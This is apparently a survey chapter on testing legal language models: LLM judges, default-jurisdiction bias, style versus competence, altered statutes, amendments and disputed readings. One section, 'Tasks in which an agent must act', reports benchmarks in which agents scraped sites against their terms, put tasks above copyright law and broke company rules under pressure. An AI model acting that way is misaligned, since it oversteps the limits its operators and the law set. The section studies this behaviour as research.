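*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring or hiring. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the extracts, each of which concerned one article of the EU's AI Act. The prompts steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three legal experts labelled each extract by rating the probability that it complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

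This corrects a weakness of *Safety Compliance*, the European Union project described earlier, which treated the verdict its generator was prompted to write towards as the correct answer. The lawyers' ratings suggest that steering towards compliance mostly worked. The lawyers gave the top rating 111 times, close to the 120 there would have been if all three had given it to every extract meant to comply.

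Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one lenient annotator, and leaving both out raised alpha to 0.786. The models were compared with the median rating. For one extract, on risk management for credit scoring, the ratings were 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 was counted as exactly right even though one of three lawyers had thought compliance very unlikely.

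Some models did very well by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. This does not make it more reliable than the lawyers, because a median evens out individual differences and is easier to match than any one person's rating. The models also received the relevant article in the prompt, so the test measures how they apply a supplied text, not whether they would have found it.

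Other models were too lenient. The smaller o3-mini rated compliance higher than the lawyers' median on 54.2% of extracts and lower on only 1.7%. A judge this lenient would give good marks to a student model that missed breaches. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its other three scores got worse.

Average agreement can also hide errors that the judge shares with the generator, because a few dozen random answers may include none of them. Fan and colleagues did not test whether a judge prefers confident, well-organised prose when the law is equally good or bad. Developers can look for shared errors by replacing one rule in a correct answer with its counterpart from another country and checking whether the judge lowers the mark. If the judge gives both versions the same mark, it cannot detect that the model has applied the wrong country's law.

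### Questions that name no country

None of these scores measures which country's law a model applies when the user does not say where they live. Wang and Suresh's audit measured this with prompts written for the purpose. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real questions people had asked chatbots. Its test for US bias covers American laws, institutions and norms in responses to questions that do not indicate a jurisdiction. One of the questions is "When was the first child labor law passed?" An answer would fail the test if it gave an American date as if no other country had such laws.

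One evaluation covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Responses failed in 9.13% of cases without web search and 13.13% with it. English-language search results may themselves be largely American, so search may not bring in a wider range of sources. Only Gemini improved significantly with search. The statistical tests were only for improvement, so they cannot establish whether the four-point rise in the overall failure rate was more than chance.

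These rates are much lower than in the audit, where the models assumed US law for 23.6% of English prompts without special instructions. But the two are hardly comparable, because every prompt in the audit depended on local rules, while only 247 of the 3,077 questions in *WILDSEEK* (8%) concern legal matters. Many of the others, such as which foods are high in protein, give a model little chance to assume a country. A rate for legal questions alone would be more useful to someone developing a legal model, and it might be much higher.

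The judge was GPT-5.4 mini. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 222 responses by hand, and after discussion their agreement reached 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a scale similar to Krippendorff's. Their labels confirmed 87% of the failures the judge flagged, and the judge caught 75% of the failures they found. If the same figures hold for US bias, the true rate without search is about 10.6%. They may not hold, because they cover several kinds of failure together and an American company's model might be especially likely to miss an American default.

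*WILDSEEK* is also limited to English questions and detects only bias toward the US. Ceron and colleagues would record no US bias in a student model that assumed German law for everyone. To detect that error, a developer needs test questions that vary or omit the location, and a scoring rule that gives credit for asking where the user lives.

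## Telling legal competence from legal style

A student model that trains on model-written answers about German law can learn both what the answers conclude and how they are written, and the style is usually easier to learn. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed this outside law in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights, mostly on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students had not improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and more data of the same kind did not help. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so an LLM judge would not have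 revealed the problem.

The study also found that imitation could improve accuracy on a narrow task that the examples covered, but not in general. After training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote to resemble those in one factual test, the student became much more accurate on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy.

Legal projects since then have mostly chosen narrow tasks and started from stronger models, and the better projects take their correct answers from statutes and courts. On a multiple-choice examination, LegalOne's largest model outscored the model that had written much of its training data, and style alone cannot explain that result. But the German study found much larger gains on open answers than on multiple choice, and SafeWorld's student model learned when to give a warning better than it learned which rule to cite. General models can show the same imbalance.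 *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on a Polish legal examination. The examiners praised the models' style and language, but no model wrote a consistent judgment based on the right provisions.

### A definition that can be tested

Surface mimicry means reproducing the tone, format and citations of local legal writing without applying the rule correctly. A single answer rarely reveals it, because a mimic can be right by luck or habit. Pairs of questions are more informative. Take a case and change one thing that decides the outcome, either a fact or the rule itself. A mimic answers the original correctly and the changed version in the same form, perhaps with the same citations, but its conclusion doesn't change as it should. Over many pairs, the rate of mimicry is

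M = (pairs with the original right, the form kept and the new conclusion wrong) / (pairs with the original right)

One such pair may be an ordinary mistake, but a high rate of them across many norms means the model's conclusions depend too little on the facts and rules that should decide them.

A model could lower M by changing its answer whenever anything in the question changes, so a test also needs edits that should make no difference. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, state both requirements formally. If f(x) is the model's conclusion in case x, and τ(x) is the case after an edit, a competent model should satisfy

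f(τ(x)) = f(x) when the edit is legally irrelevant

f(τ(x)) = y_τ when the edit is legally decisive

where y_τ is the correct conclusion after the edit. Both conditions concern only what the model outputs, so a developer can test them without settling whether the model understands anything.

### Invented and altered statutes

A model cannot have memorised a law that a researcher has just invented. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) therefore tested GPT-3 on short computer-generated statutes, laid out like the US Code but written with nonsense words. One section defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and its subsections define those terms. GPT-3 had to decide whether a given subsection applied to, for example, Alexis, who is a "portle".

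GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on the simplest statutes, but about 97% of its errors across the nonsense-word tests came from applying a provision that did not apply. Since half the questions had the answer "no", it wrongly applied the simplest statutes in roughly four out of ten such cases. Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to recite 530 real sections of the US Code. It always produced text in Congress's formal style, often with numbered subsections, but never the exact wording. Only eight of the recitations were closer to the requested section than to any other in the same part of the code.

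The experiment used GPT-3, which is long obsolete. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on the simplest statutes from 78% to 100%, so a model can fail such a test because it has not understood the form of the question. A fair test should include a few examples from unrelated norms.

Later benchmarks use more realistic law. *OpenExempt* (2026) generates new cases on demand instead of relying on a few hundred handwritten ones, as an earlier tax-law test did. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five judgment-prediction systems respond to 31 kinds of statutory change and found significant limitations. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark for Taiwanese law, describes the problem as models falling back on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

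A correct conclusion on a legal test is weak evidence of competence. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked models about amendments that postdated their training, without letting them look anything up. ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right outcome about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done about as well. The models could not have known the new rules, but they could have expressed doubt and rarely did.

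Citations can be just as uninformative. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, gave 13 models either the version of a statutory section that governed the case or the current, amended one. On 428 questions where the amendment had changed the relevant rule, the wrong version lowered the answer score by 0.45 but the citation score by only 0.04. A section keeps its number when it is amended, so a citation check barely detects the error. The lower answer score also shows that the models' answers depended on the text they received, which counts in their favour.

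Other models' answers depend less on the norm they name. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same and changed the norm in question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, and the question is first whether this violates the right to private life, then whether it violates the ban on torture. Seven open models named the right authority in 67–100% of their answers. But in a similar test on confidentiality agreements, the correct answer changed with the clause in 12 cases, and the models changed their answers in only 50–67% of these. Even this may overstate their competence, since rewording a human-rights question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts. The samples are small, but a model trained for legal reasoning showed no clear advantage.

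### One decisive fact

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of changed facts and the closest thing to an experiment on synthetic legal training data. It presents 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. One version in each pair comes from a real case whose facts establish the charge. In the other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed one decisive condition so that the charge fails, for instance by making the act self-defence.

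The labels are much more reliable than those in most of the training sets described so far. Two master's students in criminal law independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs, and a law professor decided the 1,492 they disagreed on. The review removed 1,086 pairs.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on both versions of the training pairs, then tested them on new pairs and on 270 cases from two other collections. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write four versions of each of these cases, with decreasing amounts of evidence. Only the first two contain enough to establish the charge. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B in percentages. The score on matched pairs is an average over the two verdicts and is close to plain accuracy.

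| Version of Qwen3-8B | Score on matched pairs | Guilty despite insufficient evidence (two collections) | Not guilty despite sufficient evidence (two collections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.6 | 85.0 / 63.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 98.9 | 94.3 / 96.5 | 6.4 / 1.5 |
| Edited with PROSE | 91.5 | 45.7 / 49.5 | 13.6 / 13.8 |

The fine-tuned student was almost perfect on new pairs of the kind it had trained on. On the other collections it answered "guilty" for nearly every defendant, whatever the evidence, and its accuracy was about 50%, the same as always answering "guilty" would give. In the second collection, it answered "guilty" on insufficient evidence far more often than before training. The other student, GLM-4-9B, showed the same pattern.

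The way the pairs were made is one plausible explanation. In almost two thirds of them, the innocent version contains an excuse, such as self-defence, mental incapacity or being too young. In the other collections, no excuse appears and the proof is missing. A student that had learned to answer "guilty" unless it found an excuse would produce almost exactly these results. Wang and colleagues also suspect this kind of shortcut. However, the source cases, the generator and the type of change all differed between the two tests, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from changing the generator.

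PROSE, the paper's own method, makes a small correction to part of the untrained model. This makes the model less likely to convict wrongly, while limiting the effect on correct convictions. On the matched pairs, PROSE did worse than fine-tuning, but it did much better elsewhere. The corrected model still convicted in almost half the cases with insufficient evidence.

A decisive fact can also be a date. *Time as Structure* (2026) moves one date in a judgment step by step across a statutory limit. A system that follows the statute should change its verdict exactly once, at the limit. The first version of the test changed only the main date, so an employee's dismissal letter could contradict the date of dismissal. The models answered without pointing out the contradiction. After the researchers corrected the texts, the accuracy of two models that answered directly rose from 59.0% to 64.6% and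 from 58.8% to 60.2%, which suggests that the editing errors had made the models look slightly worse than they were.

### Details that should not matter

Edits that leave the law and the material facts unchanged can be hostile or harmless. Chen and colleagues used hostile ones, such as misleading references to statutes, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a certain verdict. GPT-5.2 kept exactly the same list of applicable statutes in only 5.7% of these cases, though this is a strict standard because adding one peripheral provision counts as a change. When the edits were legally decisive, the same model scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer and 0.69 for choosing the correct statutes. It therefore responded to decisive facts, but also to edits that should not have affected its list of statutes.

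Their remedy, LexGuard, has models propose facts and statutes and uses a logic program to check whether each statute's conditions are met. This raised the share of unchanged lists to 26.0% and the score for correct statutes to 0.77. The gain on decisive changes is useful, but LexGuard still changes its list in about three quarters of the hostile cases, which is far from stable.

Legally irrelevant edits can also affect how models perform. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) changed legally irrelevant facts in real judgments, such as a person's gender, and found widespread inconsistency and bias. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) surrounded legal questions with descriptions of scenery that contained no numbers, legal terms or instructions, and found that this filler affected the models in much the same way as typing errors. Parents who write to a legal chatbot are likely to make typing errors and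 include irrelevant details.

Changing the names in a legal decision can help detect memorisation. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes a test that replaces case names and citations with invented ones and leaves the reasoning unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues similarly renamed the cited case "Doe v. Roe" in American decisions, and models then chose a different holding 0–22% of the time. They interpret this as low sensitivity to the name of a case, not as low dependence on authority in general. The surrounding text may already contain the information needed to answer, and if so, a model is right to keep its choice.

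### Tasks in which an agent must act

A model may pass all these tests and still break the law when it has a job to finish. Few benchmarks measured this until recently, but several from 2026 do. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that involve collecting content from websites whose terms or robots.txt files (which list pages that automated visitors should avoid) forbid automated collection. Agents given neutral instructions complied less than 5% of the time. Breaching a website's terms is not unlawful everywhere, so this figure measures respect for stated prohibitions more directly than obedience to law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests obedience to US copyright law and reports that agents tend to prioritize the task there too.

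These failures can occur even when a model knows the rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and information about what happened to others each led to large compliance failures. Putting the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives, was not enough to prevent them. Mentioning a penalty could make compliance worse, because the model could weigh the fine against the benefit of breaking the rule. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply.

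An agent can also reach a lawful result by unlawful steps, which a check of the result alone would miss. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) therefore scores the agent's steps, including whether it checked its authorisation and limited its access to data. A billing agent that correctly cancels a teenager's membership after reading her private messages should fail such a test.

### Six tests of one norm

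The rule on minors' contracts can illustrate how these tests fit together. Suppose a 16-year-old in Munich signs up for a monthly gym membership without her parents' consent. She signs in person, so the separate right to withdraw from online purchases does not apply, and she has paid nothing. The gym asks her parents to approve the contract, and they do so 20 days after receiving the request. By then she no longer wants the membership and has never used it, but the gym insists on its fee. She is not bound, because section 108 of the German Civil Code gave her parents only two weeks to approve.

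| Part | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic case | Nothing | Not bound, because the two weeks had passed |
| 2. Decisive fact | The parents approve after 10 days | Bound |
| 3. Irrelevant detail | The girl's name, her sport and the tone of the gym's letter | Not bound |
| 4. Altered rule | The prompt contains an invented version of section 108 that allows four weeks | Bound under that version |
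| 5. No country | No place, currency or other clue to the country | Ask where she lives, or state an assumption |
| 6. Action | An agent has the file and must send a payment reminder | Send no demand, and explain why to the gym |

A model that always answers "not bound" passes parts 1 and 3 but fails parts 2 and 4. Part 5 uses the same idea as Wang and Suresh's audit of chatbots' default jurisdictions. Part 5 should also include a second turn in which the user names California or China, because a model could otherwise pass by asking for the location every time and ignoring the reply.

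Moving the date of approval one day at a time makes part 2 more revealing. A model that applies German law changes its answer once, after day 14. If it has learned the Chinese period instead, the change comes after day 30. Under Californian law, the girl can cancel whether or not her parents approve, so the answer should never change. When the answer changes, if it does, can therefore show which jurisdiction's rule the model is using, even if it cites section 108 every time.

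The six results need a joint score, which counts a norm as passed only if all six responses are right. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes all six for

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or 53% of norms. Real errors are seldom fully independent. With 90% on every part, the joint score could be anywhere from 40%, if the failures never fall on the same norm, to 90%, if they always do. The average over the parts is 90% in every case, so it cannot distinguish between these models. For a joint score of 90% with independent errors, a model would need about 98.3% on each part.

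The results for PROSE suggest that independence can be a fair approximation. Among pairs where the untrained Qwen model had wrongly convicted in the innocent version, the edited model corrected 85.3% of those verdicts and kept 90.8% of the matching correct convictions. If the two outcomes were independent, it would get both verdicts right in 77.4% of pairs, and it did so in 76.3%.

### An experiment that could separate law from style

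Even a perfect test of a trained student model cannot show what the synthetic data contributed, because the model's earlier training may have already covered the law. A controlled experiment would train three copies of the same student on different data and compare them with a copy that received no further training. One would train on answers written by lawyers, one on answers from a generator, and one on answers that have the style of legal writing without its substance. All three would get the same number of examples, of similar length and on the same provisions.

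The style-only data are the hardest to design. They could consist of answers that describe the facts in proper legal German, cite the relevant sections and stop before applying them to the facts. The student would then learn the tone, format and citations but never see how a fact leads to a conclusion. Since it would also learn to leave questions open, every copy would need the same final instruction to give a verdict. This design may be better than using answers with wrong conclusions, which would teach false law, or shuffling answers among the questions, which would teach the student to ignore the facts.

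The experiment would also have to test the copies on provisions left entirely out of training, so that none could pass by remembering an answer. The training examples should come from one model, and the test cases from another model and from lawyers. Both sets should include the same kinds of change, which would isolate the effect of the generator better than the comparison in PROSE. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

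If synthetic data teach law, the student trained on them should beat the style-only student on the joint score, including on held-out provisions and cases from the other generator. If they teach mainly style, both students should improve on open answers graded by an LLM judge, but neither should improve much on decisive facts or altered rules. An intermediate result is also quite possible, in which the student trained on synthetic data applies the trained provisions better but does not improve on others.

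Detecting a ten-point difference in the joint score would take roughly 400 norms, or 2,400 test items, if the students' results were unrelated. Fewer might be enough, because all the students would answer the same items. This is a lot of work for lawyers, but Wang and colleagues' reviewers completed more than 25,000 readings. The lawyer-written training set would probably cost more than the test.

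No published study appears to have run this experiment. Bashir and colleagues held out provisions but had no training data from lawyers and no style-only data. Wang and colleagues varied the generator, the source cases and the type of change all at once. Gudibande and colleagues measured style and accuracy separately but did not separate them in their training data.

### Whether lawful outputs are enough

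Some developers may find all this unnecessary. If a billing agent reliably sends lawful letters, the gym and its customers have what they need, whether the agent applies section 108 or imitates people who do. Most people obey laws they could not explain, and a simple program that counts 14 days gets the deadline right every time without understanding contract law.

This objection is sound where the inputs are narrow and known. But a programmer can read the 14-day rule in the program and see where it stops applying. Nobody can do this with a fine-tuned student, so we can only infer its reliability from tests, and only for cases like those tested. The fine-tuned model in PROSE would have looked reliable to anyone who tested it only on pairs from its own generator. Suppose 95% of a service's cases resemble the training data, and the student gets 99% of those right but only half of the rest.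 Its overall accuracy is about 96.6%, but nearly three quarters of its errors fall on the 5% of people with unusual cases.

Models can also handle some unfamiliar cases. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments with a rule that bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. The difficult cases are a visitor in brand-new shoes, who breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with dirty feet, who does the opposite. Earlier experiments of this type found very high correlations between people's judgments and those of language models. Models can therefore weigh a rule's wording and purpose much as people do, at least for everyday rules. These results don't show whether a student model trained on synthetic German examples can do the same with section 108, but the six-part test could help to answer that.

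## Laws that change and laws whose meaning is disputed

A student model that passes all six tests on section 108 has passed them for one version of that section. Legislatures amend statutes, courts overrule precedents, and lawyers disagree about what an unchanged sentence requires. A training set that was correct when written can therefore become wrong, or it can teach one side of a dispute as settled law.

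### What an amendment leaves behind

Under section 574b of the German Civil Code, a tenant can object to a notice of termination on grounds of hardship. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough. *Asking For An Old Friend*, the German study of amended statutes, uses this change in a test question. A tenant emails an objection on 20 February 2025, and the landlord rejects it because it is not a signed letter, which would have been a valid reason two months earlier.

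A training example from 2024 teaches the landlord's rule as it stood before the amendment. The amendment does not undo that example's effect on the student's weights, and the base model was probably also trained on years of older guides and forum posts that give the same rule. If nine out of ten fine-tuning examples also give the old rule, and no question mentions a date, a student that always picks its most likely answer will never give the new rule, though it will still cite the correct section.

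Training data should retain some old law, because old law still governs events that took place while it was in force. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004. Under the Inheritance Law of that time, an audio-recorded will could not override a notarised one. The Civil Code that took effect in 2021 ended this priority, and models that applied the Code to the dispute reached the opposite result. LegalOne's developers kept only legal documents from the past five years, which reduces outdated text but also removes some of the law that applies to such cases.

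### Tests on amended statutes and overruled cases

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, 115 of the 312 questions involve law that changed after the models were trained. Another 113 involve law that changed before training, but the facts fall under an old version. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes on each set. For the last column, the system extracted the date from the question and used two search methods to search only provisions valid on that date.

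| Model | From memory | With web search | With dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Law changed after training* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 83.5–87.0 |
| *Old version governs* | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8–81.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.2–50.4 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions from memory, so its low score partly reflects caution. Models that used web search scored about 0.2 points lower (out of 1) on facts from before October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour the current text. The dated statutes helped most. Even with them, only 46–51% of answers on the recent amendments had fully correct reasoning, though 83–87% reached the right outcome.

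Models also struggle to recall which version applied when. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked for the version in force. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 60.6%. On average, 85.2% of the errors had the right statute but the wrong version label. Some of these may be errors in the form of the answer, since GPT-5.4 often left the label out. Recognising the right version is evidently easier than recalling it. When the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on a certain date, GPT-5.4 was right 90.8% of the time with reasoning switched on.

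Fan and colleagues found that models recited the 2021 and 2022 versions of Chinese provisions best and did worse on both older and newer ones. Those years are close to the models' training cutoffs. The models seem to know best the law that was current when their training data were collected, which leaves them weak on recent amendments and on historical cases.

Overruled precedents are harder to track than amended statutes, because nothing in the old judgment changes. A generator given that judgment will write examples that match it but teach overruled law. Only a later judgment shows that the precedent was overruled, and models can miss this even when they have the later judgment. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models 236 overruling opinions of the US Supreme Court and asked which earlier cases each had overruled. Gemini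 2.5 Pro named all the overruled cases for 73% of the opinions, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. GPT-5's score was 82% for opinions since 1954 but 35% for the 17 from before 1882.

One opinion in the test, *Payne v. Tennessee*, overruled two precedents, but a model named only one. A developer who relied on that answer to clean a training set would have kept examples based on the other precedent. The dataset also leaves out cases that later courts only narrowed or distinguished, which are harder to classify.

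### Four ways to keep a model current

The simplest remedy is to put a date in every training question. If each question about section 574b states when the tenant objected, the student can learn the old rule for objections up to the end of 2024 and the new rule for later ones, even if old examples outnumber new ones nine to one. The statute records that Bashir and colleagues used have no dates, so each would need a field for its period of validity. Generators also make many mistakes with such material. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from pairs of old and new provisions, and legal experts rejected 385 of them. In some, both versions led to the same result, and in others the answer was legally wrong. Even correct dated examples cannot teach an amendment that parliament passes after they are written.

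Updating a model after an amendment requires retraining, and *GAIus* (2025), a paper on a legal assistant, estimates that a model covering many statutes might need it every few days. Retraining can take little computation, as Bashir and colleagues' short training runs show. It takes more work to find every example that the amendment has made wrong, including examples about other sections that depend on the amended one, and to have lawyers check the replacements.

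Retraining may also teach a model the new wording of a law but not the new rule. For *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had law students invent 180 amendments to China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, then compared ways of updating four Chinese models. The table shows the published scores as percentages, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Recites the amended text | Applies it to a case |
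|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.6 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 66.0 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.7 | 36.4 |
| Fine-tuning with model-written questions and answers | 73.2 | 38.6 |
| Direct editing (ROME) | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Keyword search | 11.8 | 35.8 |
| Correct text in the prompt | 39.2 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning all weights ruined one model. The other three recited 77–94% of the amended provisions word for word, but their average score on cases rose by only about one point. In another method, each model wrote a question about the amended article, answered it with the new text in view, and then trained on the result. This method is the closest to how legal developers use synthetic data. It produced the best recitation and a small average gain on cases, but it badly damaged the models' knowledge of statutes that had not changed. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and stronger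 ones may generalise better. Still, a developer who tests only recitation could easily conclude that an update has worked when it hasn't.

Direct editing tries to avoid retraining by finding the weights that store a fact and changing them. Most editing research concerns short facts, such as who holds an office. Wang and colleagues point out that the new fact in a standard editing test averages about seven letters, while an article of China's Criminal Law averages 136 Chinese characters. In LeKUBE, three of the four models could not answer any of the cases after being edited with the ROME method.

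Many edits in a row cause further damage. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested methods on about 500,000 questions drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Models updated with ROME and similar methods collapsed within a few hundred edits. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning held up for about 100,000 updates, and blending each new LoRA correction with the earlier ones kept the model stable for longer. A country's codes change much more slowly than Wikidata, so the collapse within a few hundred edits matters more for law than the decline after about 100,000. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that a newer editing method was on average 66% more effective than older ones and took 4% of the time most of them needed. Editing may therefore improve, but success with general facts does not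 show that a model can apply an edited statute.

### Where supplying the current text fails

Giving the model the text of the law when it is asked a question has produced the best results so far, and a developer can correct the database the day an amendment takes effect. This requires a database with the dates of every version, and it slows answers. In the tests by Thede and colleagues, retrieval at most doubled the response time. It performed much worse when a question depended on two facts, because the system found both in only about 10% of cases. Legal questions often depend on two provisions, such as one section that sets a time limit and another that defines when it starts.

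Retrieval can also make answers worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to change answers it had got right. A search system that doesn't use dates will often find such documents, since the old and new versions of a section share most of their words. When *Asking For An Old Friend* removed the date filter from its system on a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially. The weak keyword searches in LeKUBE and CrossLex suggest that the quality of the search matters as much as having one.

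Small models may not use the right text even when they have it. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested Qwen3.5 models on exams for lawyers in Bangladesh. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly three times. On the English version of the 2022 exam, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, scored 7 out of 100 without legal text and 2 with retrieved sections. After training on synthetic examples that included the relevant law in the prompt, it scored 34 with retrieval. With the same training, a model with 2 billion weights rose from 18 to 26, while one with 4 billion went from 46 to 45. Synthetic examples can apparently teach a very small model to use the law it receives, but larger models may already be able to.

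Fan and colleagues combined training with retrieval. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a web search tool and a database of 16 Chinese statutes in all their versions, and used reinforcement learning to teach it when to search and which date to include. The trained model scored 96.7% for reciting provisions as they stood in a given year, compared with 63.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering without retrieval. That lead mostly reflects the ability to look up the text. On the six other tasks, the trained model's average rose from 33.5% before training to 49.1%, a good result for a small model and slightly above DeepSeek-V3.2's 48.4%. Its searches also included dates at least twice as often as those of comparable systems.

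A date filter doesn't always find the governing law, however. Under section 2 of the German Criminal Code, if the law changes between the offence and the judgment, the court applies the mildest version. A system that retrieves only the law in force on the day of the offence can therefore return the wrong, harsher version. Wang and colleagues note that the choice between old and new law can depend on the severity of the penalties. Civil statutes often have their own transitional provisions. These rules for choosing between versions change less often than the statutes they govern, so they are a better subject for training examples than the text of any one version.

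Kolt and colleagues recommend regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, which an AI system can search while it works. Bashir and colleagues also name retrieval as their next step. The evidence favours keeping the current law in a database and training the model to find and apply it.

### Readings that a generator treats as settled

The current text of a law does not always settle what it means. *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024) examined how GPT-4 interprets constitutional principles, comparing its arguments in bioethics cases from the Italian Constitutional Court with those of the applicants, the state and the court. One case concerned whether the law could limit parentage in a same-sex civil union to the biological mother. Another concerned whether Italy could refuse to recognise a foreign decree that named two men as a child's parents after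 surrogacy. GPT-4 consistently came closer to the applicants' progressive readings, and often overlooked the competing values that the state or the court had raised.

The applicants' readings were not necessarily bad law, since constitutional courts do change their minds. But a generator with this tendency would write training examples that present the applicants' position as simply what the constitution requires. The study covers one model from 2024 and a small set of cases on morally charged subjects, so newer models may lean differently or less strongly. In Wang and Suresh's audit, the instruction to give a single answer made models commit to one country's law. That instruction probably also keeps models from mentioning disagreement within a country's law, though Wang and Suresh did not test this.

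To teach a student model that lawyers disagree about what a law means, a single training answer has to set out both readings, who supports each, and whether a court has decided between them. If the readings appear only in separate examples, the model learns how often to choose each one, but not that lawyers disagree. German legal commentaries already label views as the prevailing opinion or a minority view.

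Common training rewards discourage such answers. In the European compliance project that accepted only "permitted" or "prohibited", a student that answered "the courts disagree" would have scored no higher than one that gave the wrong verdict. Scoring can also hide disagreement, as the median ratings in AIReg-Bench did. A developer could instead keep every lawyer's rating and reward a model for reporting their disagreement. But a student that presents every rule as debatable is no use to parents who need to know whether 14 days have passed, so examples of disputes should be based on actual conflicting judgments or commentaries.

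Practice can also depart from the written law, and vary by region. Before Germany legalised limited possession of cannabis in April 2024, possessing a small amount was a crime nationwide, but prosecutors could drop minor cases. The usual limit was six grams in Bavaria, while prosecutors in Berlin could drop cases involving up to 15 grams. A generator given only the statute would have correctly written that possession was a crime, but a resident of Berlin would have learned little from this about what was likely to happen. A good training example would have stated the rule and the local practice separately, without presenting leniency as a right.

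### Who decides which reading the model learns

Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation as a design decision for an AI system that follows law. A developer might choose textualism, which follows the words of a statute, or purposivism, which gives weight to its aim. The lower courts and the Federal Court of Justice disagreed over this choice in the 1987 German case on a spouse's death during divorce proceedings. A model trained on the lower courts' reading before that judgment would have produced an answer telling the widow that her argument was wrong.

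AI companies now make most of these decisions. Kolt and colleagues point to an alternative, experiments that draw principles from public deliberation. A public process is well suited to broad questions, such as whether a model should present both sides of a constitutional dispute, but less suited to deciding whether section 1384 applies by analogy. Courts have the authority to decide that, but they rule only on the cases people bring, and lower courts can disagree for years.

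Ministries have legal expertise and answer to elected governments, and some are already involved in building models. The justice ministries of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are working with two universities on the "generative language model of the judiciary", a project that helped to fund *Asking For An Old Friend*. Their involvement does not mean that they choose which interpretation of the law the model is taught. But a ministry with that power would have a conflict of interest, because governments are parties to many legal disputes. In the Italian cases, the state defended one of the competing readings. In Tamil Nadu, the state government is arguing in court about what its own Act on cattle slaughter means.

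The open language model Apertus is a documented case of values chosen for one country. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 with a Swiss AI Charter, which sets out principles for the model's behaviour and draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. During training, a language model scored possible responses to contentious questions against the charter. Anyone can read and criticise the charter, which is an advantage over unpublished guidelines. However, researchers at public institutions wrote it, and neither parliament nor the voters adopted it. It also concerns general values, so it does not determine which reading of a Swiss statute is correct. The scoring model's assumptions can also influence how the principles apply.

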